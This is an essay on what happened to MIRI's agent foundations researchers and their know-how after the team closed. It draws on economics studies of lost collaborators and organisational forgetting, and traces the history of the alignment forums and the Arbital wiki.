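Other people have started to learn the theory of condensation. *A summary of Condensation* explains how it relates to natural abstractions, and *Elementary Condensation* is by a reader who came across the paper, which is about forty pages of mathematics, and wanted to know why it was attracting attention. Many agent foundations papers have had less uptake, though explaining a theory is much easier than extending it.

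### Regrouping at Resolution

About two years after the closure, several of these researchers had an employer again. In June 2026, *Import AI 461* (Clark, 2026) reported the launch of Sequent, a nonprofit started by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team and from Timaeus, a group that studies how neural networks learn. Sequent, which soon changed its name to Resolution, aims to employ 40 to 80 people within two years. Its plans listed agent foundations as one possible area among many.

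In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Jeremy Gillen announced that he, Demski, Eisenstat, Garrabrant and Kaarel Hänni would form a team to continue "in the spirit of the MIRI Agent Foundations team". Their current projects include understanding concepts, which builds on condensation; trust and legitimacy, which builds on Demski's work; and better foundations for game theory. They are one team with several agendas, which falls between the two models that people argued over in 2024. Resolution gives its research directors substantial autonomy over direction, culture and hiring.

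Gillen calls the projects examples, so someone may still be working on a topic he leaves out. Still, Cartesian frames and infra-Bayesianism appear only in his list of past results that the team wants to build on, and Vanessa Kosoy, who originated infra-Bayesianism, is not on the new team. Factored space models are on that list too, but Garrabrant is on the new team and could take them up again. Some former members may also have left the field, since MIRI's announcement named only Garrabrant and referred to the rest as "others".

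The new team is funded from a much larger grant. Resolution said in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* that $108 million is guaranteed and $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. The whole grant is about 2,000 times the size of the one AFFINE received in 2025, though it also has to pay for many other kinds of research. It was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation. Resolution is starting with no other funder, so its agent foundations team again depends on a very small number of people continuing to think the work is worthwhile.

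Gillen shares much of MIRI's pessimism. He thinks this research, like most AI safety work, is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence comes soon, and he generally considers delaying superintelligence a higher priority. He hopes AI will speed up the research but is unsure how much. He was worried that Resolution's plan to automate alignment research might help make AI more capable, and says joining is not an endorsement of everything it does. Ngo, in *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, goes further and says he cannot in good conscience recommend working there, in part because he thinks the alignment community often adopts strategies that backfire.

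The team's hiring plans matter more than its size for passing on know-how. Resolution says that researchers learn through long experience and intensive mentorship which theorems to prove, but it does not currently plan to recruit people who need much mentoring, and admits that this may hurt the team. Gillen wants to hire experienced researchers first, then interns and juniors. Until he does, five people carry on the MIRI tradition within Resolution. For the motivation behind the work, he recommends starting with *Embedded Agency*, from 2019, and the papers in MIRI's 2017 research agenda, all of which members wrote before the closure.

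### The Superalignment team

OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team in May 2024, weeks before MIRI's theorists left. The team had set out the year before to solve the alignment problem in four years. According to MIRI, Jan Leike, the team's co-leader, said that it had struggled to get the computing power it needed and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

Leike joined Anthropic the same month, and some of his former colleagues joined him. He said that his new team would work on supervising systems that are hard for humans to evaluate, on weak-to-strong generalization and on automating alignment research, all of which Superalignment had worked on. Ilya Sutskever, the other co-leader, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June. Superalignment's work resumed within weeks, whereas MIRI's theorists waited about two years for a shared employer.

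The most likely reason is that rival companies wanted the Superalignment researchers, whose experiments used language models that several companies had and produced results useful for products. Agent foundations research needed little money beyond salaries, but in 2024 nobody was competing to pay them. People who move together to a similar employer can keep their shared shorthand and continue their arguments, but they can't take everything. OpenAI kept the Superalignment team's code, internal models and unpublished results, and its exit agreements discouraged former employees from discussing what had gone wrong. MIRI's theorists had less to leave behind, and Demski and Eisenstat kept talking to each other throughout, which is probably a large part of why the team could reassemble in 2026.

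## Measured effects of losing colleagues

Nobody can say how much better MIRI's theorists would have done if their team had stayed together, because there was no comparable team. Comparing their work before and after the closure would not help much either. Groups often break up because the work is going slowly or their leaders have lost interest, so it is easy to blame the breakup for a decline that had already begun.

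Economists have avoided this problem in larger fields by using natural experiments, in which researchers lost colleagues for reasons unrelated to their work, such as a sudden death or the Nazi race laws. Other economists have used data from shipyards and aircraft factories to estimate how fast an organisation loses what it has learned.

### Star scientists who died suddenly

The best-known study of deaths, *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008), began with 10,349 American life scientists who stood out for their grants, citations, patents or prizes. From these, Azoulay and his colleagues picked 112 who had died suddenly between 1979 and 2003, aged 67 or younger and still doing research. The 112 had 5,267 co-authors on the faculties of American medical schools. Azoulay and his colleagues matched nearly all of them with co-authors of eminent scientists who did not die,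 based on career stage, earlier output, and how old and how close the collaboration was.

They counted each co-author's papers every year, giving more weight to papers in journals whose articles attract more citations. Apart from a constant, their model is

$$\mathbb{E}[y_{jt}] = \exp\big(\beta\,\mathrm{After}_{it} + f(\mathrm{age}_{jt}) + \delta_t + \gamma_{ij}\big),$$

where $y_{jt}$ is the output of co-author $j$ in year $t$, and $\mathrm{After}_{it}$ is 1 once star $i$ has died and 0 before. The other terms absorb the effects of career stage, calendar year and anything permanent about the pair. The main estimate was $\beta = -0.086$, which multiplies output by $e^{-0.086} \approx 0.918$, a fall of about 8%. When they left out papers written with the star, the fall was still about 5%, so the survivors also did less work of their own. The loss became statistically significant three or four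 years after the death, and they found no sign of recovery.

Broken-off projects do not seem to explain the losses that followed a star's death. The average pair had written fewer than three papers together, the last about nine years before the death, and frequent or recent collaborators did not lose significantly more than the rest. The star's influence does not clearly explain the losses either. Co-authors lost no more when the star had sat on the panels that award government grants, though Azoulay and colleagues could not rule out influence over journals.

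Subject did seem to matter. The model implies a fall of about 17% for the quarter of co-authors whose own papers overlapped most with the star's, against about 6% for everyone else, a difference that is only just statistically significant. Co-authors also seemed to lose more when the star's work was highly cited, but not when the star was merely well funded. Azoulay and colleagues concluded that the survivors had lost a source of ideas.

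If something similar holds in alignment theory, closing a group may set back the work of people who never belonged to it and had not coauthored anything with its members for years. An 8% fall is modest, but these biologists had thousands of other people in neighbouring subjects to learn from. Agent foundations has a few dozen at most, so each loss would be harder to replace.

Counting papers weighted by journal would be a poor way to measure conceptual alignment research, because most of it appears on forums or is never published. A group that published three papers on a flawed definition would also score higher than one that spent the same months finding the flaw and dropping the definition. Counting forum posts would have a similar problem, since the most prolific posters do not necessarily have the clearest ideas.

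### Inventors and their co-inventors

Azoulay and colleagues expected the deaths of less distinguished scientists to have smaller effects than the deaths of stars. Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018), in *Team-specific capital and innovation*, studied ordinary inventors. They linked American patent records to tax records and matched 4,714 inventors who had died at 60 or younger, each with an inventor who was born in the same year, had the same number of patent applications and was alive when the other died. They then compared 14,150 surviving co-inventors of the inventors who had died with 13,350 co-inventors of the matches.

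Before the deaths, earnings and patents followed similar paths for the bereaved inventors and the comparison group. Eight years later, the bereaved inventors earned about 4% (about $7,000 a year) less than they otherwise would have, and their citation-weighted patent count was 15% lower.

Much of this loss was in joint work. Averaged over the years after the death, the number of patents fell by about 9%, but the number that did not involve the dead inventor fell by about 3%. The biologists, in contrast, lost mostly their own papers. Inventors also lost more if they had worked with the dead person for longer or more recently, or if that person was a co-inventor on a larger share of their patents.

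Jaravel and colleagues wanted to know whether good partnerships are found or made. If they are found, an inventor who works near many others in the same specialty should recover faster, because a new match is easier to come by. Such inventors did find new partners sooner, but their earnings and patents suffered just as much. What predicted the size of the loss was how long ago the pair had first filed a patent together, and four more years roughly doubled it. So they concluded that partners become more valuable to each other mainly through experience of working together, which a newcomer cannot supply at once. They call this value team-specific capital. (They cannot fully exclude the possibility that well-suited people also tend to meet earlier.)

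Unlike these inventors, members of a disbanded theory group can go on working together, as some of MIRI's former theorists did, because their colleagues are still alive. Anyone can also ask them what they meant by a definition. The death studies count the end of joint work as part of the loss, but joint work need not end when a group disbands. Jaravel and colleagues found that the effect persisted when the two inventors worked for different organisations, which suggests that the partnership had value even without a common employer.

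A breakup is worse in another respect. Each inventor lost one co-inventor and usually kept a job. When a group of four closes, each member may lose three close collaborators and a salary at once. None of the estimates measures the combined effect of these losses.

### The dismissals of 1933

In 1933 the Nazi government broke up whole departments, which is closer to the closure of a group. A law passed that April removed political opponents and Jews, including people with only one Jewish grandparent, from the German civil service, to which most professors belonged. Waldinger (2010), in *Quality Matters*, counted 224 mathematics professors in German universities at the start of 1933. The government had forced out 41 of them by the end of 1934. Those 41 were 18% of the professors but had produced 47% of the citation-weighted publications.

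Göttingen lost 10 of its 17 mathematics professors and Berlin University lost 5 of 13, while 15 of the 33 departments lost nobody. In 1934 the minister of education asked David Hilbert how mathematics in Göttingen was doing without Jewish influence, and Hilbert replied that there was "really none any more".

In *Peer Effects in Science* (2009, journal version 2012), Waldinger followed physicists, chemists and mathematicians at German universities from 1925 to 1938. He compared those who lost many colleagues, or very good ones, in the Nazi dismissals with those who lost few or none. He found no evidence that the dismissals reduced the output of the professors who remained in the same department, even when the people dismissed were outstanding.

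Because most of the dismissed scientists had gone abroad, their joint work with those who stayed almost ceased. In an early version of *Peer Effects in Science*, Waldinger reported that a professor's output depended strongly on having good co-authors, wherever those co-authors worked. Jaravel and colleagues, citing a 2011 draft, say he found that losing one co-author of average quality cut a researcher's output by 13% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry.

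For doctoral students, though, the department mattered a lot. *Quality Matters* covers the 690 people who earned doctorates in mathematics at German universities between 1923 and 1938. Waldinger measured a department's quality by its professors' average citations before the dismissals. He used the dismissals to estimate how much quality affected students, assuming that departments with and without dismissals would otherwise have followed the same trends. The table gives the effect of raising quality by one standard deviation, a common measure of how widely departments differ.

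| Outcome for the student | All 690 students | Effect of one standard deviation better faculty |
|---|---|---|
| Published the dissertation in a top journal | 24% | +13 percentage points |
| Became a full professor | 19% | +10 percentage points |
| Had any citations in later life | 30% | +16 percentage points |
| Average lifetime citations | 11 | +6.3 |

These effects were large, and some lasted a whole career. Most of the dismissed professors emigrated at once and could not go on supervising unofficially. The universities often took years to replace them, partly because the state did not want to pay both a dismissed professor's pension and a successor's salary.

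If teachers' departures hurt students more than anyone else, closing a theory group may mainly hurt the people who would have trained there. MIRI's team had no junior researchers when it closed, so in its case these are people who never joined, and nobody can count them.

Waldinger's third study, *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (2016), compared the loss of scientists with the loss of buildings, using the fairly haphazard destruction of universities by Allied bombs during the Second World War. He estimated that losing 10% of its scientists lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, while losing 10% of its buildings lowered it by 0.05. Departments recovered from the bombing but not from the dismissals, even in the long run. Losing star scientists did the most damage, which Waldinger put down to their role in attracting other good scientists.

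The four-to-one ratio is not a reliable guide to modern laboratories, which rely on much more expensive equipment. A theory group spends little on anything but salaries, so its people are nearly all it can lose.

### Co-authors and neighbours

Waldinger found that dismissals lowered the output of departments for decades but did not lower the output of the professors who stayed. The departments probably declined because they lost the work of the people dismissed. The mathematicians who stayed at Göttingen could write as many papers as before while the department produced far fewer, and if the vacancies stayed empty or went to weaker candidates, its output would stay low.

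The contrast between co-authors and neighbours is harder to dismiss because it appears in all three data sets. About 12% of the biologists worked at the same institution as the star who died, and they lost no more than the others. Jaravel and colleagues found no harm to the earnings of 13,828 inventors who had worked for the same employer as someone who died but had never shared a patent with them, or to the earnings of co-inventors of co-inventors.

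Perhaps having colleagues nearby does not make established researchers more productive. Once they have their own contacts, they get ideas from people who work on the same questions, most of whom are elsewhere. Students do not have such contacts yet, which would explain why the department mattered so much to them. This explanation would also fit David Kaiser's finding that young physicists mostly learned Feynman diagrams in person.

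But a measured effect of zero can also result from two effects that cancel out. When an inventor died, co-workers at the same firm were slightly more likely to have a job afterwards and filed slightly more patents. Jaravel and colleagues suggest that a death may open up promotions and free up resources. A professor in a shrunken department in Germany might similarly have lost good conversations and gained laboratory space, but we can't tell from output alone whether this happened.

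The co-author estimates are the relevant ones for a theory group, because four people who share an office, write together and work on one problem are co-authors as well as neighbours. The neighbour estimates apply better to the rest of the organisation. The theorists' departure probably did not measurably harm the work of MIRI's communications staff, so an organisation that looks only at its remaining staff may conclude that the closure did no harm.

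The studies disagree about close collaborators. Closeness made little difference among the biologists, but it was one of the best predictors of the loss among the inventors. Jaravel and colleagues think the difference may come from the star biologists, who pass ideas down to many people, including those they rarely work with. A small group may contain both kinds of tie. Scott Garrabrant's idea of embedded agency influenced people who never worked with him, and a closure does little to undo that influence. Another colleague may have contributed by finding flaws in Garrabrant's arguments, and that help would end if the two stopped talking.

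### When outsiders move in

Azoulay and colleagues ended *Superstar Extinction* by remarking that for every research community that shrinks after a death, another might grow to take its place. They mentioned Max Planck's quip that science advances one funeral at a time. Eleven years later, Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin (2019) tested the idea in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*

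One study examined the narrow subfields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active. After a death, the number of papers in the subfield by the star's collaborators fell steeply, while the number by people who had never written with the star rose by about 8%. These newcomers drew on a different body of earlier work, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. Few of the stars had been in a position to block anyone's grants or papers when they died, so outsiders seem mostly to have been reluctant to challenge them. Fewer outsiders entered subfields where the star's collaborators formed a close circle or held influential posts.

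Both studies can be right, since a star scientist's death can leave their collaborators worse off and the field better off. Someone who talked only to the former collaborators would hear about the loss but not the gain.

The same might be true of a theory group. Someone who wanted to study trust between AI systems without using Löb's theorem might have felt that the subject belonged to MIRI. With the group gone, they could start from economics or experiments on language models, for example, and might find something MIRI's theorists would not have looked for.

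There are reasons to doubt that newcomers would replace a closed theory group without help. The biologists who moved into a subfield after a star's death already had laboratories, salaries and grants, and the field kept its funding. When a theory group closes for lack of support, the funding disappears too. Each subfield also had many biologists working nearby, while few people are in a position to move into agent foundations.

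Closing a group also does not remove its leaders from the discussion. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky are still well known in the field, and a newcomer might find their pessimism more discouraging than competition. Even when a leader does leave, that is not always enough to draw newcomers in. According to William Thurston, few people knew the state of the art in foliations even years after he moved to another subject.

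A closure is more likely to free a problem from one framing if funding for the problem continues and is open to people who would frame it differently. Resolution's grant for a team made up largely of former MIRI researchers helps preserve their know-how, but it probably does less to encourage rival approaches. One could check this in a few years by looking at who writes about trust between agents and whether they build on the tiling papers.

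### How fast organisations forget

The studies of people measure what the survivors produce. Another group of economists has tried to estimate how fast an organisation's knowledge itself wears away when it stops using it. Their starting point is the learning curve, the observation that a factory needs less labour per unit as it gains experience. Older models treated experience as the total number of units ever produced, which can only go up. The forgetting model lets it decay:

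$$K_t = \lambda K_{t-1} + q_t.$$

Here $K_t$ is the stock of knowledge in month $t$, $q_t$ is the new experience gained that month, usually measured as the number of units built, and $\lambda$ is the share of last month's stock that the organisation retains. If $\lambda = 1$, no knowledge is lost and the model reduces to the older one.

Suppose that $\lambda = 0.95$ and production stops. Then $q_t = 0$, and every month multiplies the stock by 0.95. After two idle years the share remaining is

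$$0.95^{24} \approx 0.29.$$

About 29% is left, and half the stock has gone after 13 or 14 months.

*The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings* (Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple, 1990) estimated $\lambda$ at about 0.75 for American shipyards that built Liberty ships, standard cargo vessels, during the Second World War. This means that a yard lost about a quarter of its knowledge every month. *Learning and Forgetting* (Lanier Benkard, 2000) estimated $\lambda$ at about 0.96 for the production of Lockheed's L-1011 airliner. When production fell sharply in the mid-1970s, the labour needed for each aircraft went up, which the older model cannot explain.

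| Case | $\lambda$ per month | Left after one idle year | Left after two idle years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberty ships (Argote, Beckman and Epple) | 0.75 | 3% | 0.1% |
| The worked example | 0.95 | 54% | 29% |
| L-1011 airliner (Benkard) | 0.96 | 61% | 38% |

The shipyard figure is hard to believe if taken literally, because it implies that a yard closed for a year would have to start almost from nothing. Peter Thompson (2007) re-examined the Liberty ship programme with better data and estimated a much lower loss of around 4 to 6% a month, close to the aircraft estimate. A small error in $\lambda$ also matters a great deal over long gaps, because the model raises $\lambda$ to a high power.

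When a factory loses 71% of its stock of experience, its performance falls by less than 71%. A common rule of thumb in aircraft manufacture is that each doubling of experience cuts the labour per unit by 20%, which makes labour per unit proportional to $K^{-0.32}$. With 29% of its stock left, a factory would need $0.29^{-0.32} \approx 1.49$ times as much labour per unit. That is a serious setback, but the factory would still be far better off than one that had never built an aircraft.

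One cannot apply this to a theory group that has been apart for two years, as MIRI's had. The method works for shipbuilding because a shipyard builds nearly the same ship over and over, so one can count ships and compare the hours each took. A theory group does not prove the same theorem twice, so there is no sensible unit for $q_t$ and no labour per unit from which to estimate $\lambda$.

The model also has an odd implication for research. If a group gains the same experience $q$ every month, its stock levels off at

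$$K = \frac{q}{1-\lambda},$$

which at $\lambda = 0.95$ is 20 months' worth. After five years of steady work the group would have more than 95% of the knowledge it could ever have, and a further ten years would add almost nothing. This may be reasonable for the skill of riveting a hull, which needs constant practice. It is a poor description of a subject in which a problem published in 2013 was still useful to people writing in 2025.

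A smooth rate of decay makes most sense as an average over thousands of workers who leave, change jobs and get out of practice. A group of four theorists loses knowledge in separate pieces, and the chance of losing each piece depends heavily on how many of them understood it. Suppose that after some years each former member has a 30% chance of being unable to explain a given argument, because they have forgotten it, died or taken a job that leaves no time to answer questions. If these failures are independent, an argument that only one member understood has a 30% chance of being lost, while one that all four understood has a $0.3^4$ chance, or less than 1%.

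The 30% figure is invented, and the members would not forget independently, since people who stop working on a subject together tend to forget the same parts. Still, the difference is large enough to guide anyone who has time for only a few interviews. People will probably still remember the shared arguments next year, so it would be better to begin with whatever each person was working on alone.

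## Forum archives and the Arbital wiki

Anyone who plans to interview a theory group's former members should first find out what they have written outside their papers. Alignment theorists have written a great deal on public websites, where they have argued about their work for more than ten years. MIRI ran a forum for agent foundations from 2015 to 2018. Its contents then moved to the Alignment Forum, which shares its posts with the larger discussion site LessWrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky designed Arbital, an online encyclopedia, for finished explanations. The project ended in 2017, and its website gradually stopped working until LessWrong's developers moved the pages in 2025.

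### MIRI's forum

Before the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum existed, many of its later users discussed decision theory in a closed email group or on LessWrong, according to *Welcome new contributors*, Patrick LaVictoire's introduction to the site. MIRI wanted a place for mathematical collaboration that newcomers could find and join. Researchers used the forum privately for several months before MIRI opened it to the public in March 2015. MIRI's *Introducing Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum* (2015) lists some of the posts already there, including Paul Christiano's on self-improvement and Nate Soares's on why an agent cannot compare its options just by conditioning on taking each one, a difficulty close to the problem of the \$5 and \$10 notes. The archive includes ideas from the email group only if someone wrote them up again.

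The forum had a deliberately narrow scope. Academics whom MIRI had sent to LessWrong had wondered why people were discussing polyamory, cryonics and Harry Potter on the same site as decision theory. So LaVictoire listed subjects that moderators might close, including general machine learning, philosophy of mind, futurism and existential risk, unless someone applied them directly to a relevant problem. The rule makes the old posts easier to use, since nearly all are technical, but it also kept out some discussions in which researchers might have explained why they cared about a problem.

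Within days of the launch, LaVictoire, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein each wrote a digest of recent work on one topic, with links to the posts. The topics were updateless decision theory, idealised machines that can answer questions about one another, and corrigibility. A digest like this is useful to later readers because someone who understood the discussion at the time selected the important posts.

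### What a comment thread keeps

The discussion under *New forum for MIRI research* (2015), the launch announcement on LessWrong, shows why LaVictoire changed a rule. He had discouraged "anything that cannot (yet) be usefully formalized or modeled mathematically". Someone objected that this would rule out using informal examples to work out what to formalise, and might encourage people to add mathematics for show. He changed the rule to discourage "non-technical philosophizing" instead. The welcome post contains only the new wording, and the old wording survives because he quoted it in his reply. Authors change papers for similar reasons, but readers seldom see the earlier version or the objection.

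A longer dispute in the same thread was about whether MIRI should start from theory at all. One participant argued that theory and practice nearly always advance together. MIRI could begin, for example, with a recommendation system that respected its makers' values, since existing ones were probably showing whisky adverts to alcoholics. The same person thought time spent on AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power, was probably a complete waste, because real AI would be a patchwork of special methods and nothing in it would resemble AIXI.

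A researcher who worked for MIRI while studying for a master's degree in AI replied that you could first design a safe AI with idealised parts, such as Solomonoff induction, a perfect method of prediction that no computer can run. You could then ask whether a practical method, such as deep learning, predicts well enough to replace it. The design would depend on what each part does, not how it works, much as a programmer can ignore most hardware details.

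This reason for studying unrealistic agents differs from the two that people later gave for MIRI's proof-based agents. Scott Garrabrant said these agents were a tractable example of agency in general, and another defender said a safe AI would actually use proofs. All three accounts may be right, since the 2015 researcher was discussing idealised models in general. But the 2015 comment is better evidence in one respect, because the researcher wrote it while doing the work and could not have adjusted it to fit the results.

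Participants in the thread also made admissions that would be unusual in a paper. The critic expected human-level AI in 10 to 15 years and said a theory-first approach would be useless until it was nearly complete. The researcher thought such an early date fairly unlikely and agreed that partial solutions would be worth having in case it happened, but did not know a good way to develop them. Another participant's median estimate was around 2070. In 2024, MIRI's leaders closed the Agent Foundations team because they no longer expected results soon enough, a concern similar to one an outsider had raised nine years earlier.

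Threads are worse at recording how a disagreement ended. This one wanders into whether Alan Turing or Charles Babbage deserves credit for the computer, and nobody sums it up. Alexei Andreev, who built Arbital, said that people in this community very rarely summarise a debate for the public. The best recent exception he could think of was a discussion between Yudkowsky and Christiano that Taylor had mediated and then written up. Without her write-up, readers would know nothing about it. They know nothing about most phone calls, private chats and whiteboard sessions, where theorists probably settle more questions than they do in comments.

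### The Alignment Forum

By 2018 the old forum had become difficult to maintain. Another reason for replacing it, according to *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta*, was that agent foundations was only one approach to alignment and its researchers needed to talk to people taking other approaches. EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum* says LessWrong's developers announced the trial version on 10 July and launched the site on 29 October.

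Habryka (2018), in *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*, reported that his team had worked with MIRI to import everything from the old site, forward each old web address to the matching page on the new one, and email contributors about the import. Forwarding matters because researchers cite forum posts by their addresses, so even a complete archive can become hard to use if the links break. The move was easier than later rescues because the old site still worked and its owner helped.

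Only members can post directly on the Alignment Forum. It had 50 to 100 members at launch, and *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, on the forum's own site, gives the same range. Members' posts and comments also appear on LessWrong, where anyone can reply, and members can promote good replies to the Alignment Forum. An outsider's objection that no member promoted is only on LessWrong, so a person trying to find out why a team dropped an idea should look there.

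The developers asked 34 people they had invited to the trial what they wanted to read, on a scale where 4 meant a post every week or two. New theoretical research scored 4.4. Informal discussion of methods and background assumptions, including why people pursue one agenda rather than another, scored 4.1, and clearer explanations of earlier work scored 3.7. These researchers wanted to read the kind of knowledge that papers usually leave out, though this does not show that they would write it.

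An event during the trial suggests that researchers will sometimes write up their ideas if somebody sets aside the time. Readers noticed a sudden rush of posts, and one of the organisers explained that participants in a MIRI summer programme had spent the day writing up ideas they had been thinking about, to get used to turning an idea into a post. The previous year's attempt had produced about two posts. Several readers complained that so many at once left little attention for each, which probably meant fewer useful replies, but the ideas were at least published.

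Writing for a forum is voluntary, so small annoyances matter. On the old forum, one user could write essays in an ordinary editor for LaTeX, the standard system for typing mathematics, and paste them in. On the new site, copied formulas turned into useless text or stayed invisibly linked to the originals, so that editing one changed the other. The user expected to reuse parts of these essays in papers and did not want to copy every formula by hand. The developers soon let people write in plain text again.

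Forum posts are also less permanent than they look. In 2018 an author could turn a published post back into a private draft at any time. The developers did not let people delete comments, because the replies would have lost their context, but an author could erase a comment's text. People have copied posts from both sites into datasets that AI models can search, and such a copy may be the only trace of a post its author has withdrawn.

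Habryka's team considered starting a conference or a journal, as earlier generations might have done, but thought a forum would give faster and fuller peer review. Others now think the field needs a journal as well. *An Alignment Journal* describes plans for one with an editorial board and philanthropic funding. The journal's advisers include Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute. A journal could give theorists the academic credit that adamShimi found they lacked. It would do less to record failed attempts unless its editors published the referees' reports or asked for papers about such attempts.

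### LessWrong's annual review

LessWrong has thousands of new posts a year, far too many for a newcomer to search for the good ones. Each December its users go back over posts from the year before last year's end, and try to decide which "stood the tests of time", as Raemon, one of the site's developers, puts it. Users nominate posts and then spend four weeks reviewing and debating them. A final vote takes two weeks, as LessWrong explains. Voters have a limited number of points, and a vote of strength $n$ costs

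$$\frac{n(n+1)}{2}$$

points. A vote of strength 1 costs 1 point, strength 4 costs 10, and strength 9 costs 45, so it is expensive to put everything behind one favourite.

*Voting Results for the 2023 Review* and *Voting Results for the 2024 Review*, which came out in February 2026, give these figures.

| | Posts from 2023 | Posts from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Written | 6,264 | 4,826 |
| Nominated | 662 | 671 |
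| Received a review and a positive vote | 209 | 196 |
| Kept as the best of the year | 50 | 50 |
| People who wrote reviews | 100 | 94 |

The reviews are more valuable to an archive than the ranking, because reviewers have had a year or more to see whether an idea led anywhere, and their judgement is attached to the original post. The organisers singled out Ryan Greenblatt's reviews of 2023 posts for stating clearly what was wrong with each one and how its author might improve it.

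The review covers only a small part of the site, however. More than 4,000 posts from 2024 received no nomination, and a technical note that interests only a few people is unlikely to get one, particularly if it describes an approach that failed. Technical posts also depend on the few people able to review them. Vanessa Kosoy, who originated infra-Bayesianism, stood out among the reviewers of the 2024 posts. A voter commenting on *Are we full of bullshit?*, a post about the latest review, worried that only very active users read enough to spend all their points. According to the post, users argue every year about whether the review is worth the time, and each time decide that it is.

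### The plan for Arbital

Forums collect discussion in the order it happens. Yudkowsky wanted a place where people could find the best explanation of an idea, and in the summer of 2014 he proposed one to Andreev, a programmer. Andreev looked into earlier projects for organising knowledge, found that practically all of them had died, and said no. He changed his mind early in January 2015, while looking for a startup idea. He thought that at worst he would make a tool useful only to Yudkowsky.

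Yudkowsky designed the product and Andreev wrote the code. By the summer of 2015 they had a plan in five parts:

1. Explanations. Each page would teach one concept, and the software would arrange pages into a sequence that suited what a particular reader already knew.
2. Debate. People would write blog posts and comments on the same site, so that discussion of a subject stayed in one place.
3. Notifications. Readers would learn of new pages and replies, and authors would learn when somebody proposed a change.
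4. Rating. The site would work out which pages and comments were good, and resist people who tried to cheat.
5. Karma. Users would earn a score that affected what they could do, and the designers would have to decide how a score in mathematics should count in art.

The team worked most on the first part, the system for writing explanations. Readers could hover over a link to see a short summary. Authors could write versions of a page, called lenses, for different audiences, and mark what a page taught and what a reader needed to know first. But writing explanations as separate pieces that still fit together was very hard, and for a long time the team adjusted the system with only about 30 pages to test it on.

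At the end of 2015 Andreev opened a private version to MIRI. Eric Rogstad and Stephanie Zolayvar joined him in April 2016, and the team made mathematics the main subject because they thought a site about AI safety alone would not earn enough respect. Yudkowsky wrote a guide to Bayes' rule, and Soares wrote one to logarithms. In August the company raised \$300,000 from about nine investors, most of whom invested because of Yudkowsky. At its busiest, Arbital had about a dozen regular authors who each wrote a few pages a week. It had perhaps 50 to 200 readers a day, most of whom came from Yudkowsky's older Bayes guide.

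The team then took control of the design from Yudkowsky and moved to the second part of the plan. Users could now vote on a claim by giving it a probability, and writers could reuse the claim in other posts. Andreev burned out at the start of 2017, and when he came back he no longer believed in this approach. Rogstad and Zolayvar left. Andreev spent the rest of the year on a blogging site for mathematicians. He got encouraging replies from many of the hundred or more bloggers he had emailed, but then found he could not work on it. He shut down the company and arranged to give the software to MIRI.

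The design itself had been hard to pass on. Yudkowsky had written a 55-page description late in 2015, but Andreev estimated that the team had built only about 15% of what Yudkowsky wanted, and that specifying even that 15% would take about 200 pages. Someone who had worked at Arbital said that even after several long conversations with Yudkowsky, people still proposed things he thought were very bad ideas. Some of this may only mean that Yudkowsky, who was not in the office every day, had too little time to explain. Harry Collins warned that knowledge nobody has explained yet feels the same to the person who needs it as knowledge nobody can explain.

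### Why few people wrote for it

Andreev concluded that nearly everyone wanted to read intuitive explanations but almost nobody wanted to write them. He had found the same with debates. People told him they would love a better place to argue, but he gradually realised they were imagining somebody else doing the work.

Several people who discussed the closure blamed the company instead. Arbital had stayed invitation-only, and some people who asked how to help were told there was a waiting list. One person searched for links from LessWrong posts to Arbital's explanations of AI safety and found none, though someone else remembered adding at least one. Andreev's *Arbital* (2015), the site's page about itself, said in the version he last edited in August 2016 that everyone could contribute explanations. But the permissions stored with that page allowed ordinary visitors only to propose changes,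 which someone with more rights had to approve.

Closed access probably kept some authors away from Arbital, but it cannot be the whole explanation. MIRI's researchers had access from the end of 2015, and Andreev says many months passed before any of them except Yudkowsky slowly began to use it. The researchers had plenty to explain about AI safety and already had their own forum. Andreev later wished he had pushed to move that forum to Arbital, since the forum's users were easy to reach.

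The founders were also criticized for building an expensive product without testing whether anyone would contribute, when they could simply have asked. They had asked, and people said they liked the idea, but a better test would have been to ask each person for one finished page before building anything and count how many arrived. Yudkowsky replied that his design included rewards for authors, which the team never built. He said he had never expected the versions that were built to attract many users, and had told the team so.

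Rewards seem to matter. One mathematician agreed to think about writing for Arbital but never did, yet found it almost too easy to answer questions on Math StackExchange, where somebody else had already chosen the topic and a good answer quickly brought thanks and votes. A founder of the Czech Wikipedia community argued that people misunderstand Wikipedia. Dedicated volunteers write most of it, rather than passing visitors, and they have their own ranks and rewards and a chance of gaining influence.

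Differences between the two formats may explain why the same small community filled its forums and left its wiki nearly empty. A forum post has its author's name on it, often answers a particular person, and gets replies within a day. A wiki page usually has none of these features, and its writer also has to anticipate what a stranger will not know.

### Decay and copies

Arbital's website stayed online for years after the company closed, but less and less of it worked. *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* reports that by 2025 nobody could register or log in, and pages loaded slowly or not at all. Search had also broken, and restrictions on Google's hosting service made it hard to repair. Even while people could still log in, contributions went unpublished. In September 2019 Anton Chaynikov proposed two changes to the page about Arbital, and neither had gone live when a volunteer copied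 the site.

That volunteer kept much more than the text. The copy of this one page shows when each edit was made and by whom, the names of the 25 people who liked the page and its view count, 2,591. The text also shows some of the project's history, because in the phrase offering explanations for "everything", that word is crossed out and replaced by "math". GreaterWrong, an alternative website for reading LessWrong, also kept a copy of Arbital for years. That copy was fast, and people found it useful for linking, but it lacked many features, including the switch between lenses and the probability votes.

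Someone who only wanted to read about Bayes' rule could have used either copy, but the volunteer's is better for a historian because it shows who changed a page and when.

### The import to LessWrong

On 20 February 2025 the LessWrong team published a selection from the Arbital pages, which it had moved to its own wiki with MIRI's help. The import covered Arbital's public pages, so it left out anything written in private areas of the site. Yudkowsky alone had written roughly a quarter of a million words, mostly about alignment, and Soares, Christiano and others had added more.

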